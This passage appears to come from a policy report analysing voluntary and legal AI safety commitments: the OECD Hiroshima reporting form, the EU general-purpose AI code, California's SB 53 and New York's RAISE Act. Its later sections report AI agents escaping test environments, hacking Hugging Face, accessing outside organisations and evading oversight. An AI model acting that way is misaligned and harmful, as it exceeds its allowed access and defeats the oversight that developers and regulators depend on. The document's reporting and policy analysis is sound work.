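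The Brookings Institution study also notes that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others and relied on documents they had already published, even though they had the most capacity to answer fully. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's contributors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. If anything, these ties make the study's criticism of large developers more credible.

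In announcing its analysis, the OECD claimed more than it had checked. It said that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure" (OECD, 2025), but its evidence was self-reports from 20 volunteers. The OECD could accurately have said that developers report taking such steps. As written, a legislator who reads only the announcement might think the OECD had verified them.

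The OECD also displays participants' names and logos under a "HAIP Brand". It warns that a listing is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance with the code, but more people are likely to see the logos than the warning.

The form may have helped the organisations that completed it. Several participants told the OECD that the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Ema and colleagues interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 participants, and many described similar benefits. This is believable, because someone who has to describe a company's incident procedure may discover that nobody is responsible for it. But the benefit is modest, and the evidence comes from those who chose to take part. The other eight participants, including Anthropic, gave no interview.

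### Making one measure count several times

Harmonisation makes commitments easier for companies to keep only if the work they do for one scheme also counts under others. The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one standard to those of another.

The OECD's original form, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, roughly maps to the actions in the G7 code. It prints the numbers of the relevant actions next to the heading of the section on finding risks. But that section corresponds to four actions, so a reader can't tell which of them a particular answer is meant to satisfy.

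A more useful crosswalk starts from one measure. The example in the table is a company having outside experts attack a model before release.

| Text | Matching clause | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Commitment 1 | Have staff and outside experts attack new models |
| Seoul commitments | Paragraph 1 | Assess risks before release, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
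| OECD form, 2025 | Question 1c (actions 1, 4, 6 and 10 of the G7 code) | Describe how it tests systems |
| OECD form, 2026 | Question 2 | Tick a box for independent red-teaming and state whether a national AI institute was involved |

A company that runs this exercise once can use it in all four places, though work accepted in one place may not be enough in another. KDDI's interviews, for example, were an acceptable answer to the OECD's question but would not satisfy the first White House commitment, which calls for people to attack the model. A crosswalk therefore has to show which clause is stricter as well as which clauses share a subject, so that a company can't meet the loosest clause and claim credit under the strictest.

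The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* refers to many more outside standards. Organisations can tick boxes to show that they use the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST (the American standards institute) or international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. There is also a box for the EU's code of practice. A tick shows that the organisation uses the standard somewhere, but not which safeguard relates to which clause, so a buyer who insists on ISO/IEC 42001 would learn very little from it.

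A few of the form's questions match other commitments more exactly. The question about when severe risks become unreasonable refers to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. The box for reporting tests of models in different languages and cultures quotes the promise that companies made in New Delhi. A company that has kept either promise knows where to report it, and a monitor could collect the answers in one place.

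So far, though, the form has probably added to companies' work. The OECD warns on its website that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, or equivalence to one. Unless a government accepts the form in place of a report it already requires, companies that complete the form have one more report to write. Several Japanese companies told Ema and colleagues that coordinating the answers across departments was a significant challenge. Some interviewees hoped that national laws would eventually recognise the form, which would spare companies from duplicate reporting.

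This may help explain why Anthropic habitually links to its website. Most of the pages it cites are under the heading "Voluntary Commitments", and one set of pages can serve every scheme that Anthropic has joined. This saves the company work but leaves readers to match the pages to each scheme.

### Does a common form settle for too little?

Any common form may be limited to what the least willing participants will accept. If the OECD asks for more than a company wants to reveal, the company can decline to answer, and the OECD then has fewer reports to show the G7. Developers also helped design the form. The 17 contributors included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also SaferAI, which later gave most companies' safety frameworks low marks.

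The dispute over ranking supports this worry. Ema and colleagues presented sample criteria and a sample ranking of reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, and some participants objected strongly. The OECD later reported broad agreement that transparency should not become a competition, because rankings could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part.

The participants have a point, since KDDI would lose marks for admitting that it has no reward programme, while a vaguer company might keep them. But the lack of any comparison can also discourage participation. Bogen and colleagues observe that a company with better practices than its rivals has less reason to take part if outsiders cannot see the difference.

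Parts of version 2.0 look like the product of a negotiation. One question lists safeguards for the lawful use of training data, including consulting an intellectual property lawyer and training models in a way that makes "non-consumptive use" of the data. A company could tick both options without changing anything, because any large company already consults such lawyers, and "non-consumptive use" is closer to a legal argument for using copyrighted work than to a safeguard for the people who own it.

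Defenders of a common form reply that comparability has to come first, because people need to see which developers are giving weak answers before they can demand better ones. The first round gives this argument little support, since it produced neither demanding standards nor very comparable reports. The second form is a better test because its tick boxes let readers count how many developers use independent red-teamers, and its separate labels for model developers, application developers and deployers should stop readers from comparing a model developer like OpenAI with a school.

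Version 2.0 also has some harder questions than the form that companies accepted in 2025. Organisations have to describe who decides whether to release a system, what evidence that person needs and which safeguards must be in place. They also have to explain how they decide that a severe risk has become unreasonable. Organisations may describe their decision process instead if they have no formal thresholds, but readers then at least learn that the thresholds don't exist. The original form mentioned unreasonable risks only as an example, in a question about how organisations define and classify risks, and had no direct question about who decides on a release. Both points are close to what OpenAI and KDDI left out of their answers on testing. The OECD also now asks whether national AI institutes took part in a developer's evaluations, information that the British government has declined to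 give for individual models.

The form also seems to have failed to attract reluctant developers, though the OECD may have kept the first version undemanding for that purpose. Only six of the 20 Seoul signatories have ever filed a report: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had already published a safety framework. Some of the others could not take part because of where they are based, but at least nine come from countries whose organisations have reported: IBM, Inflection, Magic, Meta, Mistral, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung and xAI.

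This weakens the case for keeping the questions easy, at least for frontier developers. Those that answer already publish much of what a stricter form would require, and the lenient form has not persuaded the rest to take part. A long form may deter small companies, however. Bogen and colleagues suggest a separate, lighter form for organisations with limited capacity, which would let the OECD keep its expectations of the others high. They also want organisations to state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, and when.

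Even if the form asked harder questions, companies would need a reason to answer them. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments that support the Hiroshima process, and large companies that buy AI, favor suppliers that submit meaningful reports. That could matter to a developer that sells to ministries and has so far ignored the form. But buyers would have to read the answers and prefer suppliers whose answers they could check, because rewarding any completed report would mostly produce more links to company websites.

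## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union gives AI developers a legal reason to sign a voluntary code. Its AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A company that signs the July 2025 code of practice can show more simply that it complies with the Act. This is a form of co-regulation, in which industry helps to write detailed measures and a law gives them effect.

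The European Commission, the EU's executive, had already tried voluntary pledges. More than a hundred companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed its AI Pact in September 2024. They promised to draw up a strategy for governing AI, identify which of their systems the Act would treat as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. These steps were sensible preparation for a law that was coming anyway, but signing did not change how the Commission would treat a company once the law applied.

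### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

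That threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed only about five to 15 companies would have the extra duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and ask the Commission to update it.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it is unclear what a company must do in practice to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The code explains how providers can meet the duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of the most advanced models.

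### What a signature is worth

A signatory may use the code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. The Commission then focuses on whether the company follows the code, and promises it more trust and less paperwork. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Act's provision on fines, the Commission must also take account of commitments the company made in a code when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines. That is a natural reading of Article 101, but the provision does not specify whether commitments should lower or raise a fine, and the Commission might not be lenient with a company that signed the code and ignored it.

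The code's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law. Under the AI Act, regulators assume that a company complies only if it follows formal European standards, though companies can rely on the code until such standards exist. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of signing by calling it a "presumption of conformity".

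A company that does not sign the code has the same duties as one that does, but has to prove its compliance in another way. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects the company to report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to explain why they are enough. The company can do this with a "gap analysis" that compares its measures with those in the code. The AI Office may also make more requests for information and for access to the company's models, because it will know less about the company.

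So the only legal advantage of signing is that it makes compliance cheaper to prove. The saving may be fairly small for a company with a large legal department and a good safety programme. A signatory can also withdraw at any time, and a revised code applies to it only if it signs again.

### Who wrote it, and what changed

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. They worked in four groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired those three. The European Commission reports more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over three rounds of consultation.

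These participants did not all have the same access. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments through a survey, working-group meetings and separate workshops for model providers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access to the drafters. Such workshops have a practical use, since only the companies know how they test their models, but the companies also stand to gain from a weaker text. The final code came out two months late because participants disagreed, according to Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice*.

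The list of risks that a company must examine changed between drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, automated AI research, manipulation of people, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, automated AI research and discrimination were no longer on the compulsory list. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights optional.

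The final version, Measure 2.1, keeps the four remaining risks. Companies must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company decides which of them are systemic. A short list is easier to test against and fits the Act's focus on advanced capabilities. Dropping automated AI research seems the worse of the two omissions for a chapter about the frontier. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that the AI Office was briefing its advisers on the subject by November 2026 (Uuk, 2026).

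The code's four compulsory risks are still an improvement on the Seoul commitments, under which Cohere could publish a framework that left out nuclear risks and self-replication. A company that signed the safety chapter can't leave out weapons or loss of control if it has a model with systemic risk.

The drafters also dropped numerical performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains none, says not to expect any in the final version, and says that the drafters strengthened the reporting duties instead. The AI Office therefore gets more documents from companies but no common figures for comparing them.

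### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several small firms were no longer listed, and none of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, appeared.

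Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The first complaint is odd, since the code's main attraction is that it reduces uncertainty about vague duties. The second is more serious. The Commission replies that the code imposes no obligations and only helps companies meet those they already have. But the code contains many details that the Act does not, such as deadlines in business days, and a company could reasonably worry that officials would come to treat these as legal requirements.

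Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The company said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI is unusual in accepting the safety rules and rejecting the rest, although its own framework was among the weaker ones published under the Seoul commitments.

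Nine of the 20 Seoul signatories, counting xAI, accepted the safety chapter, while only six have ever filed a report with the OECD. IBM, Mistral and xAI accepted the chapter but have not filed a report. By late 2025, Mistral had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul. If it has a model with systemic risk, it now has to give a framework to the AI Office. A legal advantage seems to attract somewhat more developers than a logo does, though the comparison is rough because the law would have applied to these companies anyway.

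The commitments may not have required much new work from signatories either. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched the third draft's safety measures with passages in leading companies' own documents. Where a company already does what a measure describes, the code mostly adds a duty to report it.

### What a signatory has to send

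A company that signs the safety chapter and has a model with systemic risk must send the AI Office the items listed below. The Act sets the first deadline, and the code sets the others.

| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will |
| The full safety framework, and any update | Within five business days of the company confirming it |
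| A report on the model's risks and safeguards | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases if the company sends an interim report |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Later reports of the incident | Every four weeks until it is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |

The company must also confirm its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the incident deadlines and adds that reports must cover the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause.

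These rules close some of the gaps that Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed. Under the code, Google would have had to give the AI Office at least an interim report by the day of release. Calling the model experimental would probably not have exempted Google, because under the Act a model is on the market even if the company supplies it for free.

The code also makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework quietly. It requires each framework to have a version number, a date and a log explaining how and why the company made each change (Samwald et al.). At least once a year after release, the company has to assess whether it followed its framework and record any breaches and the reasons for them. No earlier AI commitment included keeping such a record. A company could still lower a threshold after its model crossed it, but it would have to record its reason, and the AI Office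 could ask whether that reason was adequate.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, but outsiders will mostly have to trust the AI Office to read the material that isn't published.

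The code also leaves the hardest decision, when a systemic risk is acceptable, to the company. Each signatory writes its own criteria and has to describe and justify them. Two companies could set quite different limits for the same risk and both comply, provided the AI Office accepted their reasons.

### The AI Office's powers

For the first year, the AI Office could not penalize providers. It held "technical compliance dialogues" with them and promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 but did not delay these powers or lower the maximum fines.

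The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million.

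The Commission can also fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. The fine could be hundreds of millions of euros, whereas a developer that gives the OECD a misleading answer about its testing risks, at most, removal from a list. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to answer the Commission carefully.

The AI Office quickly used these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build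 products on others' models.

The first hard case had already come in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had also gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Gao (2026) reports for the Chinese outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the complaint may have been partly about timing.

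According to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This kind of follow-up was missing after Seoul, when the British government would not say publicly whether Google had kept its commitments.

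By 6 December 2026, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission had not announced a fine or ordered any company to withdraw a model, and it does not appear to have published an assessment of how well any signatory follows the code.

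If the Commission does open a case, the Act's exemption for research may be an obstacle. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The code is clearer on this point than the Act. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to assess risks continuously "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But the Commission insists that the code does not extend the Act. If the courts find that the exemption covers these tests, that part of the code may be only a voluntary promise.

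The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. The chairs of the safety chapter recommended in 2025 that the office's safety unit grow to 100 people, and complained that Britain's institute had recruited better despite having no regulation to enforce. Several civil-society groups and researchers argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

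### The earlier code on disinformation

The EU had followed a similar process for disinformation. In 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a voluntary code of practice, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. They promised to make political advertising more transparent, act against fake accounts, and help users and researchers. They reported on their own progress.

In September 2020, the Commission found that the code had created a useful dialogue, but that platforms had applied it incompletely and differently from one country to another. Platforms had no shared definitions, and the Commission did not have the data or performance indicators to judge their work. It attributed some of these weaknesses to self-regulation itself. Europe's media regulators had also found that they could not verify the platforms' reports, which contained too little detail about individual countries.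 In 2021 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending and policy, concluded that the code had failed to hold platforms accountable.

A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments, 128 specific measures and regular reports with figures for each country. At the time, the EU was adopting the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. In July 2025, the code became an official code of conduct under that Act. Platforms can now use it as evidence that they are reducing risks, and independent auditors check whether they follow it.

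Some platforms backed out as the code gained legal weight. Twitter left altogether in May 2023, a few months before the Digital Services Act began to bind it. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would withdraw from all the fact-checking commitments before the code became official, and would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. Other large platforms also signed up to fewer commitments than they had in 2022. Politics may partly explain this, because American technology companies were turning away from fact-checking at home then. Still, the withdrawals suggest that some companies had been willing to make these promises partly because breaking them had so few consequences.

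The AI code avoids only some of the disinformation code's problems. Companies can reject a whole chapter, as xAI did with two, but can't choose among individual measures, as Google could under the disinformation code. However, the AI code has no performance indicators, and the Commission partly blamed the lack of them for the first disinformation code's weakness.

### A rescued promise or a disguised rule

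Supporters of co-regulation argue that it avoids the vagueness of voluntary promises without fixing the details in law. The AI Act is slow to amend, but the AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years. Experts can revise the detailed measures as testing improves, and companies have a reason to follow them because the underlying duties are legally binding. Unlike companies that signed the White House commitments, signatories of the EU code have to report their tests to the AI Office, which can demand more.

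Critics object that the code is not really voluntary, because companies that don't sign face closer scrutiny from an authority that can fine them. According to Bertuzzi, the American government has accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That goes too far, since Meta refused and still sells its products in Europe. But the critics are right that the code affects companies that never agreed to it. If the AI Office treats the code as the normal way to comply, companies that take another approach will have to explain it, and thirteen unelected experts will in effect have written much of the rule.

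The critics' description seems mostly accurate, but it is a weak objection to having a rule. Elected legislators imposed the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company has that duty whether or not it signs the code. It can choose only how to prove that it has done enough. The better objection is about who fills in the details and how closely the companies were involved, and it would apply equally to an openly binding regulation. Meta, which refused to sign, may still have to explain to the AI Office how its safeguards differ from those in the code.

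## State laws that hold companies to their own safety frameworks

California lets an AI company write its own safety promises but can fine it for breaking them. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to do much the same from 1 January 2027.

In the opening findings of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They therefore made the frameworks compulsory and left most of the content to the companies.

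### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a well-funded start-up with a very powerful model and low revenue could apparently ignore its duties without risking a fine under the Act.

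A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside testers and security of model weights. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them evades human oversight.

All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

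*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. It also bars the developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows the framework. The Act excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework. A company that honestly tried to keep its promise and failed could therefore still be liable.

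Companies can change their frameworks at any time, but after a material change they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the results and how far outsiders took part. Google's delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be a violation, assuming the model is above the computing threshold. Google still would not have to name its outside testers.

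Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public will not see these documents, because the Act exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will give legislators and the governor an anonymised summary of incidents each year.

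The Act also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections matter because SB 53 provides for no audits or government testing, so often only an employee knows whether a company is using a safeguard it has promised.

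Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.002 per cent of revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion under its AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A company that went a year without a promised safeguard could owe up to $365 million in penalties if each day were a separate violation, but at most $1 million if the whole lapse were one violation.

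### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's SB 53. The compromise took much of its text from the California law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Its main duty, as the law firm Davis Polk summarises it, is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a safety framework.

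| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same definition as California |
| Duty to follow own framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | 72 hours |
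| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Detailed rules | Mostly need a new statute | A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Hochul announced the New York penalties in December 2025. The bill that legislators had originally passed allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState also reports that the final Act omits third-party audits.

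The most important difference may be the new office. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. If companies start publishing empty frameworks, New York may be able to respond with more detailed rules, while California's legislature would probably have to amend the law. The lack of whistleblower protection in New York's law may matter less because several of the leading developers are based in California, where SB 53 already protects some of their staff.

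### The first alleged breach

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul signatories, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

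OpenAI replied that it had needed the extra safeguards only if the high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already had the best results in the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including an internal safety group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not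 find them ambiguous.

A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework is not a contract, and nobody knows whether a judge would treat it like one. If OpenAI's reading prevailed, the state would have to show that the model was capable of long-range autonomy, probably with the same imperfect tests. If OpenAI's clarification materially changed the framework, the company also had to publish a modified version and a reason for the change.

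Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies. They can choose their own plan and change it, as long as they follow it and don't lie about it. The dispute suggests that even these requirements are hard to enforce if a company writes its plan loosely.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since, so the allegation remains untested.

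### The hack that SB 53 missed

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place the same kind of safeguard, namely the protections against misalignment that its framework required for large-scale internal use (Fortune, 2026).

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the hack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The Act's definitions help explain why the rules did not apply. A loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment does not necessarily involve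 deceiving anyone, though someone could argue that the agents' escape belonged in this category.

The duty to follow a framework is broader than the duty to report incidents, because frameworks must cover internal use. If OpenAI's framework promised safeguards for its internal models and the company didn't implement them, it could owe a penalty even though it had no duty to report the hack.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena and said the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI.

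The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Still, the complaint reads much like an accusation of broken promises. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

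The older laws give the state some advantages. SB 53 sets a capped penalty, whereas in this case the state is also asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the dangerous testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

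The investigation also showed how hard it is to get information from a company, even with a subpoena. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which says OpenAI answered with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but if they are even roughly right, a watchdog group with no subpoena power has little chance of finding out whether a company kept an internal promise.

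OpenAI had meanwhile asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its proposed definition of these incidents is narrow, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This would include an incident like the Hugging Face hack, but not an agent taking over OpenAI's own systems, which the complaint says also happened.

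### An incentive to promise less

A law that holds companies to their safety promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a stricter promise would be worth 3 points to a company in public trust, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the company will fail to keep it. If breaking the promise loses the company 5 points, the expected loss is 1 point, which is less than the gain, so the company makes the promise. If a new law raises the loss to 20 points, the expected loss is 4 points, and the company doesn't make the promise. The public then goes without a promise that the company would probably have kept.

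SB 53 limits this retreat. A large developer cannot avoid liability by publishing no framework, and it cannot leave out a required subject. If it weakens the framework, it has to explain why. But the Act sets no minimum for how strict the thresholds or safeguards must be. A company could apparently comply by describing a very modest approach to all ten subjects.

The legislature does not discuss this incentive directly in its findings. Its closest answer is that standardised public reporting will make companies more accountable and increase competition and public trust. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argues more specifically that the law ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies. Anthropic is right that companies can't do this quietly, but they can still do it in public.

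Anthropic's documents are the best available evidence of how companies have responded. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. It kept its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document, which may go further than the law requires or differ from it. The policy says Anthropic will address additional legal requirements in separate documents.

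This split could let a company make cautious promises in the document the state enforces and more ambitious ones elsewhere, but the company may still be liable for the ambitious ones. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a court might decide that the voluntary policy fits that definition too. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

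On 24 February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic gave reasons other than the law, though the timing looks suspicious. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to improve safety. It also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

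Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. The new version keeps the existing safeguards and adds regular reports on overall risk, but many of the stricter measures are now recommendations for the whole industry. Both researchers disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

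The two Anthropic documents also differ in the range of risks they cover, which is evidence against the perverse incentive. The voluntary policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or refers to cyber operations, but the legally enforceable compliance framework, as Anthropic described it in December 2025, covers all three.

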